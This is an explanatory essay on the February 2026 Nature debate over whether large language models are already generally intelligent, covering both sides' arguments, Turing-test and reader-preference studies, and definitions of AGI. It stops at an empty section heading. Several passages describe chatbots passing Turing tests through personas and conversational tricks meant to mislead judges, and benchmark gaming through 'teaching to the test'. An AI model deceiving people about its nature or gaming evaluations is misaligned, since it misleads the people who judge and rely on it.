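# Benchmark scores and real-world flexibility: the February 2026 dispute in Nature over whether AGI has arrived

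## The Nature essay, the response and the terms they share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with general intelligence, unlike a program that does one thing well, such as a chess engine. In February 2026 the science journal *Nature* published an essay whose four authors argued that AGI already exists, in the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Later that month it published a short letter in which three other academics replied that the four had mistaken high test scores for general intelligence. The two sides disagree about what current AI systems can do, and at least as much about what "general intelligence" requires and what would count as evidence of it.

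### What Nature published

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The essay went online on 2 February and took up five pages of the print issue dated 5 February. It is a Comment, the journal's label for an opinion piece. *Nature* invited it, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The philosophy news site Daily Nous posted extracts on the day it came out, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Martin Peterson, a reader who found the essay convincing, reminded others in the comments that it was "a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper".

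According to Johnson, all four authors are at the University of California San Diego. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science. Mikhail Belkin works on the theory and applications of machine learning. Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist who studies language models, and David Danks works on the ethical, psychological and policy questions that AI raises. They had been discussing the question for about a year.

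Chen and colleagues conclude, in words quoted by Daily Nous, that "by reasonable standards" we already "have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They argue that we judge other people's understanding by what they say and do and which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. They add that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They sort that evidence into tiers, from ordinary conversation through expert work to scientific revolutions, and hold that the leading models have reached the first two. Alfredo Vannacci, an Italian critic of the essay, describes this argument in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Here the evidence is a machine's behaviour and the hypothesis is that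 the machine is intelligent.

The reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), appears on page 792 of the same volume under Correspondence, *Nature*'s name for letters to the editor. *Nature*'s author guidance, *Other submitted material* (archived in 2009), limited these letters to 300–400 words. They could respond to informal pieces such as commentaries, but criticism of peer-reviewed research had to go elsewhere. The limit may have changed since then, but letters are still very short. Vannacci's reply to the same essay, *AI and the human mind* (2026), ran to just over 200 words in the 9 April issue. So neither the essay nor the reply was a research paper, and the reply had much less space.

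Walter Quattrociocchi, the response's first author, is a professor of computer science at Sapienza University of Rome. He directs a centre for data science there and studies how information spreads and how AI affects what people know. Valerio Capraro, an associate professor at the University of Milan-Bicocca, studies human behaviour. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, founded Geometric Intelligence, a company later sold to Uber, and has written six books about AI and cognitive science.

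Much of the material in the response comes from Quattrociocchi, although people often call the response Marcus's. Its main evidence that people and language models judge things differently comes from studies that Quattrociocchi co-wrote, one of them with Capraro. He has also made the case to general readers in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a *Scientific American* article in which he put people and models through the same classic psychological tests of judgment. The blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), for instance, lists Marcus first among the response's authors. The attribution to Marcus is understandable, because he has the longest public record on the subject. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts that he and Ernest Davis were already arguing in 2019 that recognising statistical patterns is not enough for the kind of generalisation people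 manage.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published what they call "a longer version" of the letter in Marcus's newsletter, under the title *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. It was out by 18 February, when a blog post quoted it, and Marcus's preface describes the *Nature* letter as just published. The longer version runs to well over a thousand words, with sections on definitions, benchmarks, behaviour and the failings of current systems. It refers to Chen and colleagues as "writing in this journal", which suggests that the three drafted it for *Nature* and then had to cut it. The abstract of a preprint with the letter's title, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, matches the opening of the longer version almost word for word. If the old word limit is any guide, most of the longer version cannot have fitted into the letter, so a passage in the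 newsletter may never have appeared in *Nature*.

### Four terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict each small piece of text from the text before it. A phone keyboard does a crude version of this when it suggests "you" after someone types "thank". In the second, engineers train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems. Critics of the essay tend to describe LLMs in terms that fit the first stage but leave out the second. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) describes an LLM as a set of numerical rules "optimized to shift words to their most plausible neighbors". The phrase "statistical approximation" in the response's title is a similar description.

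A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. Many AI benchmarks resemble exams. Humanity's Last Exam, which *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced in *Nature* the week before the essay appeared, has 2,500 questions. Its makers wanted a harder test because LLMs were scoring above 90% on popular older ones. Riemer and Peter (2026) give sample questions in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, published the same month as the *Nature* paper, including one about how many paired tendons a small bone supports in a hummingbird. Developers usually run a model through many benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that people then read the results as evidence for or against general intelligence. The two sides disagree about that reading.

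Robustness is performance that holds when a task changes in ways that should not matter. If a model solves an arithmetic word problem but fails when someone changes the names in it, its performance is not robust.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system trained or tested on and the cases it meets later. Someone who learned to drive in a dry, flat town faces one after moving to the mountains in January. Unlike the cashier's coins, snow changes the task, and the driver needs more than steadiness to cope with it. The longer version of the response cites a medical example from Gu and others (2025), in which models still gave accurate answers when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable under minor shifts. Both results are worrying, the first because a system that gets the diagnosis right without the necessary information must be relying on some other source, which may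 not be there in the next hospital.

The response argues that high scores fail to show flexibility, meaning competence that carries over to tasks and settings for which nobody prepared the system. Marcus sums up the complaint in the preface, writing that people who announce AGI confuse benchmark performance, which is "often gameable", with "real world flexibility".

### The response as five premises

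Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not number their steps, and they move back and forth between them. Put in order, the argument of the longer version comes to this:

1. AGI has always meant flexible, general and reliable competence.
2. The essay's case for AGI relies on benchmark performance.
3. Benchmark performance is weak evidence of flexible, general and reliable competence, partly because developers can game benchmarks.
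4. A machine whose behaviour matches a person's need not have the matching ability.
5. Current systems fall short of that competence in the real world.

The first premise, about the history of the term AGI, is that its meaning stayed broadly stable until some people began to weaken it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite older definitions in support, including a formal one from 2007. They suspect commercial motives for the change, because a looser definition is easier for a company to meet. In their account, Chen and colleagues' essay relies on such a definition to conclude that AGI has arrived.

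The second is a claim about what the essay contains. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of the Turing test, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to say whether the partner is human. They treat it as one more benchmark. The essay's authors also had the test fresh in mind, because during their year of discussion other researchers at San Diego had found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, as Johnson reports.

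The third premise contains two complaints. The first, which would apply even if everybody were honest, is that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill from the setting in which people use it. A good score can therefore come from real generalisation or from recognising a familiar pattern, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. The second is that developers, because a lot of money depends on the results, train models on the benchmarks themselves or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this "teaching to the test". Their older example of gaming is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test through conversational tricks and the gullibility of non-expert judges.

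The fourth premise is a more general form of the third, but it serves a different purpose. Chen and colleagues appeal to behaviour of all kinds, including conversation, and not only to exam-style scores. They could therefore agree that benchmarks are poor instruments and still say that the overall resemblance to human thinking is too great to explain away. To rule out that reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues need the broader claim that different processes can produce the same behaviour, which the longer version of their response takes from cognitive psychology. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could then do the same with pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not think this gave the birds abstraction or flexible reasoning.

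The fifth premise shifts the subject from evidence to the machines themselves. The longer version says that LLMs lack lasting goals of their own, struggle with long chains of reasoning, depend on people to set up their tasks and correct their work, and can be thrown off by small changes in the wording of a request. It also says that LLMs have had much less effect on the economy than its authors would expect from machines with general intelligence, and it plays down the mathematical problems that LLMs had solved by then.

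### Two conclusions

From these premises one can draw two conclusions, and the response is easier to assess if they stay apart.

The weaker conclusion, that Chen and colleagues have not shown that AGI exists, needs only the first four premises: AGI means flexible and reliable competence, the essay offers benchmark results as proof of it, such results are weak evidence, and a general likeness to human behaviour cannot make up the difference. AGI might still exist, just as a student who saw the exam paper in advance may still know the subject, even though we can't judge that from the mark. The conclusion would also leave open whether somebody else has better evidence than the essay did.

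The stronger conclusion, that AGI has not arrived, needs only the first and fifth premises. If AGI requires reliable competence in the real world, and no current system has it, then no current system is AGI, however well or badly anyone argued in *Nature*. Both conclusions depend on the first premise, so a reader who rejects its account of what AGI means does not have to accept either.

The longer version draws both conclusions and barely marks the shift between them. The weaker is that benchmark performance "is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence", and the stronger is that current systems "do not exhibit the flexible, self-directed competence" that AGI was meant to name. Capraro's own summary on social media, which *AGI has NOT been achieved* reproduces, says that people who announce AGI have shifted the definition, confuse benchmark scores with the capacity to handle novelty,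 and ignore that the same output can come from quite different processes. These points all concern the argument for AGI, not how the systems perform in use, so by themselves they support the weaker conclusion, while the title of the blog post states the stronger one.

Whether Chen and colleagues proved their case in February 2026 depends on what they wrote and what evidence they had, so no later model can change the answer. But the fifth premise is about "current" systems, and those have changed. By September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying "AGI has arrived" because of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared that model with the tests researchers had proposed.

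## The essay's criteria for general intelligence

The essay starts from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Two commenters on Daily Nous took issue with this definition. The word "almost" matters because no one person can do all of these tasks. To make the idea more exact, Chen and colleagues work from cases instead of a stricter definition. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a long comment thread on a philosophy blog, quotes their plan to "triangulate the contours of the concept" from examples that run from Einstein to aliens and oracles. We can know that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it without knowing exactly where the line falls.

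The essay draws two requirements from its cases, breadth and depth. Breadth, which a chess program lacks, means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Depth means strong performance in those domains, "not merely superficial engagement", as Salvaggio quotes the essay. The standard for how much of each is enough comes from people, who are the clear cases of general intelligence.

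In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser objects that the definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He has a point, but the objection would be stronger if the essay had promised a strict definition. Deciding how much each ability should count is a bigger problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, imagine listing every type of cognitive task, weighting each one and adding up a system's scores. They argue that any such total would be arbitrary, because equally sensible weights could produce a very different one. This matters most for a machine far better than people at some things and far worse at others. The blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer to the question in the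 essay's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

The essay also lists four things that general intelligence does not require. A system need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or master everything, since no person does. It need not work the way a brain works, because what counts is what a system can do, whatever it is made of. It need not be superintelligent, which would mean outdoing people at nearly everything. Chen told Johnson that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. The response does not require perfection, universal mastery or superintelligence either, but it holds that how a machine reaches its answers matters, so the two sides disagree about human-like workings.

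### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers by how demanding it is. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people have made. They argued in February 2026 that the leading models had already reached the expert tier, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

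The essay uses inference to the best explanation to argue from such evidence to intelligence. A teacher reasons the same way when a new pupil gives sensible answers about fractions and the teacher concludes that the pupil understands them. The essay treats holding machines to a higher standard as a bias in favour of humans.

On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin denied that this is bias. He argued that an inference to the best explanation has to take in everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, until you learn that many people have spent a lot of time making imitation fruit. Maudlin also raises the old objection that a giant look-up table could produce all the right answers.

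The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes the point in more practical terms. Tests written for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the person taking the bar exam has not memorised large parts of the internet. A person's skill at one task is also often a good guide to their skill at similar tasks, which is not true of current AI systems. A teenager who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly also work out how many kiwis are in a basket when a few of them are small. Researchers at Apple found that several models did much worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark, such as one about small kiwis.

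So the same result can justify a confident conclusion about a person and a weaker one about a model. The essay's inference is still possible, but it requires more evidence for a model than for a person, from more kinds of task, and the essay's defenders can reply that there is a great deal more. Salvaggio doubts that the extra evidence helps, because engineers built these systems to produce the outward signs of thought, and testing them by the same signs is circular. This is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation, but a weaker reason to dismiss a computer program the model has written, as he partly concedes, because the code can be checked by running it.

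### The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

The essay opens with the Turing test and the finding that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That figure comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). (Bergen here is the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay.) Each judge used a split screen to exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and had to pick the human after at most five minutes. The 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as judge and as human contestant, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. If the judges had guessed, the machine would have won half of them.

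Some of the models received only brief instructions, with the information that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that the judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple fixed rules. They later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants and 396 games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

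| Machine | Persona | Time limit | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 15 minutes | 17% |

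Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Eugene Goostman as a chatbot that relied on superficial tricks and gullible judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its clumsy English and the gaps in its knowledge. At an event in London in 2014, it convinced a third of the judges that it was human.

The newer design largely addresses the objection that the judges were gullible. Judges compared the machine directly with a real person, and the machine had to be taken for the human in half the games to pass, whereas the organisers in 2014 required it to fool only 30% of the judges. Jones and Bergen's judges also identified ELIZA as a machine most of the time. Tripling the time did not help them identify the better models, and judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did no better. However, the study did not specifically recruit experts in AI or psychology,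 who might have done better.

The objection about superficial cues is harder to answer. GPT-4.5's persona, a slangy, introverted young person, closely resembles the Ukrainian boy. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdict. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than at least half of the real people it faced. But they also wonder whether those people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play a slangy 19-year-old too, which would mean that the persona was what made GPT-4.5 win.

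They think the test measures how human a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the kind of mistakes a person would make. This fits awkwardly with the essay's own criteria. According to a passage that Catholic World Report quotes, a generally intelligent system need not "understand human cultural references", yet the winning instructions called for a grasp of slang and internet culture. The result shows that GPT-4.5 could hold an adequate conversation, which is all the lowest tier requires, but it is weak evidence for anything higher.

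The drop from 73% to 36% is also evidence about flexibility. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 still had the aim of the game and the background information, but it did not work out how to behave and did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can seem human but may be less good at working out "what it would take to appear human-like". We would not consider a person very adaptable if they needed that much coaching to play a parlour game.

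### The readers who preferred machine-written prose

The essay then says that readers preferred literary texts by LLMs to texts by human experts. This fits the findings of Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), although they are more complicated. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then compared the passages in pairs, one by a person and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style. Of the readers, 28 had trained as writers and 516 were college-educated members of the public.

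At first the models worked only from instructions and a few examples. The trained readers clearly preferred the human passages. They chose the machine's passages about 27% of the time for quality and 29% for style, based on the study's odds ratios. The general readers had no clear preference on style and leaned towards the machine's passages on quality, choosing them about 57% of the time, though they hardly agreed with one another.

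Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. This reversed the earlier result. Trained readers now chose the machine's passage 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, and general readers chose it 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality.

Expert readers preferred the model's writing only after it was trained on everything the author had published. The essay's sentence mentions neither this extra training nor the disagreement between the two groups of readers. The training is defensible, since a person asked to imitate Han Kang would also read her books first, and it cost only about $81 for a typical author. The result is impressive evidence of depth in creative work, at least for passages of this length; Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models could not yet keep a long narrative coherent on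 their own. But it is poor evidence of flexibility, because a separate copy of the model was trained for each author and only had to do that one task.

### How much of the criterion the two sides share

The second premise of the response is that the case for AGI relies on benchmark performance. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the essay when they write that "much of the argument" does, but the essay's evidence only partly supports them. Olympiad medals and problems from PhD exams resemble benchmarks, since they have set questions and a marking scheme. The essay's list, in an excerpt from Chen and colleagues, also includes theorems that models helped leading mathematicians to prove and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed, none of which were devised as tests. The Turing test, the only example the response discusses, is an unusual benchmark because the judges can ask whatever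 they like. Jones and Bergen recommend it as a complement to benchmarks for that reason.

The response also overlooks the essay's point that no single test is definitive, so showing that the Turing test can be gamed removes only one piece of evidence. The remaining evidence may still be weaker than the number of tests suggests, because tests that share a weakness add less to one another. If a model does well in ten exams because it was trained on the textbooks and past papers, the tenth exam adds little to the first nine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the related point about IQ tests that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability beyond it. The essay's best answer is the variety of its evidence, and the work with mathematicians and laboratories that it cites is stronger evidence here than another exam result.

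The two sides agree on more of the criterion than the response suggests. Chen, whom Johnson quotes, wants to know whether LLMs have the "flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought", and the essay uses nearly the same phrase in its opening. Marcus complains that people have mistaken benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. Both sides therefore want flexibility and generality, but they disagree about whether the evidence shows them. The essay treated test scores, among other things, as signs that models had met a standard much like the old one. The response is therefore wrong to say that the essay replaced the old standard with test scores.

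In their response, Quattrociocchi and colleagues count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original requirements for AGI, and they also ask for reliability. The essay rejects autonomy as a requirement and is much more forgiving about errors. The response argues that commercial incentives have encouraged people to lower the standard for AGI, but according to Johnson's account of the essay, industry leaders have raised it by asking for perfect reliability or instant learning because those would be profitable.

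### Autonomy, bodies and mistakes

Chen and colleagues admit that current models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. But they argue that general intelligence does not require this kind of autonomy. Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked.

Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, thought that this asserted the point instead of arguing for it. He found it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively, and wrote that the example of an oracle that never does so does not show otherwise. A commenter on Leiter Reports added that in a truly open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so somebody has to decide what is worth doing, and if that is always the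 user, then the general intelligence is the user's. The commenter also noted that the Greeks credited the oracle with a divine purpose of its own, and that it waited for questions by choice. Another commenter replied that models which reason in writing already set themselves smaller goals along the way and return to them after a dead end. In this commenter's view, the models lack larger goals because companies that want predictable products decided against them.

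The essay makes the stronger case about final goals, since an adviser who answers every question brilliantly but never volunteers anything is plainly intelligent. But people spend all day working out what vague requests and strange situations call for, so this surely belongs among "almost all cognitive tasks". The oracle example therefore doesn't answer the response's complaint that models depend on people to formulate their tasks and correct their work, which, unlike claims about inner purposes, can be tested.

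The essay argues that general intelligence does not require a body, and that insisting on one shows a bias in favour of humans. We would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent.

Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that the definition had shifted midway. The essay first measured general intelligence against what humans can do, then called it biased to include what they do with their bodies. Story wrote that the alien might well be intelligent but would not have AGI by the opening definition. Conner similarly objected that the examples show intelligence, while the essay needs them to show general intelligence. He added that Hawking was an embodied person with goals of his own, and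 that people who think a body matters often think so because it lets a creature act and learn from the results.

Story is right that the essay's standard changes, though the essay could have avoided the problem by saying so. Its later list of domains, from mathematics to creative tasks, omits movement, so a machine without a body can qualify. The change is substantial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that recognising objects in a cluttered room and grasping things with five fingers also take intelligence, and that leaving out vision would exclude a huge part of most people's thinking. The revised list favours systems that learned mostly from text. The conclusion is therefore best read as a claim about intellectual work, which is a narrower standard than the essay's original definition.

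The essay's argument about learning also has a gap. Critics object that children pick up concepts from a few examples while LLMs need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but flexibility depends partly on how fast someone learns, because a person who needs ten years to master each new game will be of little use when the game changes.

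That leaves hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to state falsehoods confidently. The essay says that it is becoming rarer and that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, often asserted with equal confidence. Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that this comparison uses the word "hallucination" loosely, since a model's mistakes can be completely different from any a person would make. Another commenter said that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is thin, and expected her errors to tend to fall there, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. David Duffy replied that people with severe memory disorders also confabulate without losing their general intelligence.

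Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly support the essay here. In their view, a mind unlike ours should be expected to fail at things we find obvious, so a bizarre mistake does not by itself disprove general intelligence. Unpredictable mistakes are still a problem for anyone who has to rely on the answers, and the response requires reliability. The essay rejects only the demand for perfection. Reliability can fall well short of perfection, and neither side says how often, or how oddly, a system may fail before it stops counting as generally intelligent.

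## What "artificial general intelligence" meant before 2026

The first premise of the response by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is that AGI long meant "robust, flexible competence", before others weakened the term by equating it with good benchmark results or the ability to do economically useful work. The older texts do put flexibility near the centre, but their definitions differ, and some mention useful work from the start. The formal definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite also undermines their argument that behaviour is not enough.

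### Early uses of the term

One of the earliest uses of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Gubrud warned that machines that could build things molecule by molecule, together with "artificial general intelligence", would matter far more than the changes the Pentagon was then planning for. By AGI he meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition requires breadth, but it also describes general intelligence partly by the jobs it could take over.

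The term became the name of a research field a few years later. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, that a small group of researchers worked under that name after persisting through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when AI's reputation was low. Ben Goertzel, one of the group, recalled that people considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase".

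These researchers cared a great deal about learning. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". He wanted an AGI to use self-directed learning to acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills and to improve its own abilities. This supports the response on both autonomy and flexibility.

Tests were part of the field early on, too. In an online history of the field, Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, traces the concept to the "g factor" in psychology. Psychologists infer g because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the idea of general intelligence came from batteries of tests. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap by AGI researchers, proposed seven scenarios as milestones.

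The response cites Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, for emphasising open-ended learning over performance on predefined tasks. That survey reviews several ways of defining AGI, including mathematical, engineering and biological approaches. It concludes that measuring whether a machine has reached human-level AGI may be "relatively straightforward", and Goertzel gives as examples the Turing test and a robot that can graduate from elementary school or university. He found partial progress hard to measure. The robot example fits the response's description of his view reasonably well, because a robot that got through university would have coped with years of varied demands. The Turing test fits it poorly, since the response itself uses the test as an example of a benchmark that is easy to game. Chen and colleagues, who counted the Turing test as evidence in 2026, were therefore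 closer to Goertzel's survey than the response implies.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The formal definition in the response comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what expert definitions of human intelligence had in common, concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this mathematically.

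An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a numerical reward. Almost any game, problem or test can be described this way. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing system is the environment and the money is the reward. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are heavily biased, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and change the guess.

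An agent's score is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V, which lies between 0 and 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

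The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Simple environments count for more because an agent that expects simple patterns will do well in them.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

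| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

The generalist wins only narrowly because the specialist has mastered the environment with the largest weight. If the generalist scored 0.55 in each environment, its total would fall to about 0.48 and the specialist would win. A specialist in environment C alone would score 0.125. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is closer to this second specialist. It could only play chess, which has a small weight because describing the game takes a fairly long program.

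Legg and Hutter call flexibility "a defining characteristic" of intelligence. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They also warn against defining a thing by the tests for it. If "random" meant passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. They say the task is to find better tests, "not to redefine what it is that we are testing for". The response's complaint about benchmarks is very similar.

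The formula supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues less on reliability, although they describe it as having "robustness and generalization at its core". V is the expected reward, an average over possible outcomes, so an agent that always earns 0.6 gets the same score as one that earns 1 six times out of ten and 0 otherwise. An agent could also fail completely in environment C and lose at most 0.125.

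The same is true of the "autonomous goal-directed behavior" that the response counts among the original requirements. A Legg–Hutter agent has to act well to earn reward, but the environment sets the goal through that reward, so the agent never has to choose its own. On that point the definition is closer to the essay, which holds that a machine can be generally intelligent without forming its own goals.

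### A definition based only on behaviour

The formula measures only how well an agent performs, not how it works. Legg and Hutter call this approach "unabashedly functional". Discussing another researcher who wants to examine a system's architecture as well as its behaviour, they say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments.

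Legg and Hutter apply this to two famous objections. In the first, Ned Block imagines a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, much like the look-up table Tim Maudlin raised against the essay. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would count as intelligent if it could solve a huge range of problems. The second is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good answers in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concludes that correct answers do not require understanding. Legg and Hutter respond that understanding matters only if it measurably affects performance, in which case their measure already includes it.

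The definition cited in the response is hard to reconcile with the response's fourth premise, that a machine can match human behaviour without having the matching ability. Under that definition, an agent that matched people's performance in every environment would have matched their intelligence, whatever was happening inside it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that they borrow only the idea of a wide range of environments and reject the rest. They could also argue, more persuasively, that a few tests cover only a tiny part of that range, so good behaviour in the tests would leave open how a machine behaves elsewhere. That is a real objection to the essay, and Legg and Hutter would share it, but it is the response's third premise, about benchmarks, and does not need the fourth.

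The formula also cannot settle whether AGI has arrived, partly because no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but acknowledged that doing so "is not straightforward". The scale also has no mark at which AGI begins. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score very well on it, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

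The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that any definition of intelligence involves judging which abilities are desirable, and that the apparent neutrality of "universal intelligence" hides this judgment. Legg and Hutter themselves concede that their measure of complexity depends on the choice of a reference computer, and that a different choice can change how two agents rank.

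### Learning instead of skill

François Chollet's definition would have supported the response better, although the longer version does not cite it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) writes that intelligence is marked by "flexibility and adaptability" rather than by skill itself. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He argues that a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while hardly generalising. Chollet later built puzzle tests around this idea.

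On this view, two systems with the same skills can differ in intelligence because one needed far more training. A critic of benchmarks can therefore distrust a high score because of how a machine was trained, without claiming anything about its inner workings. The view also counts against the essay's comparison of the slow and the fast chess master, because by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. Legg and Hutter similarly write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence.

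In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, Marcus defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's or better. The response attributes almost the same standard to the whole field, including the reliability that Legg and Hutter's formula lacks. Marcus also proposed five tests, among them cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing long programs without bugs. People are paid to do both kinds of work, and both are much harder to prepare for specifically than an exam. Marcus evidently thought that the right tests could provide some evidence about general intelligence.

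### Definitions based on useful work

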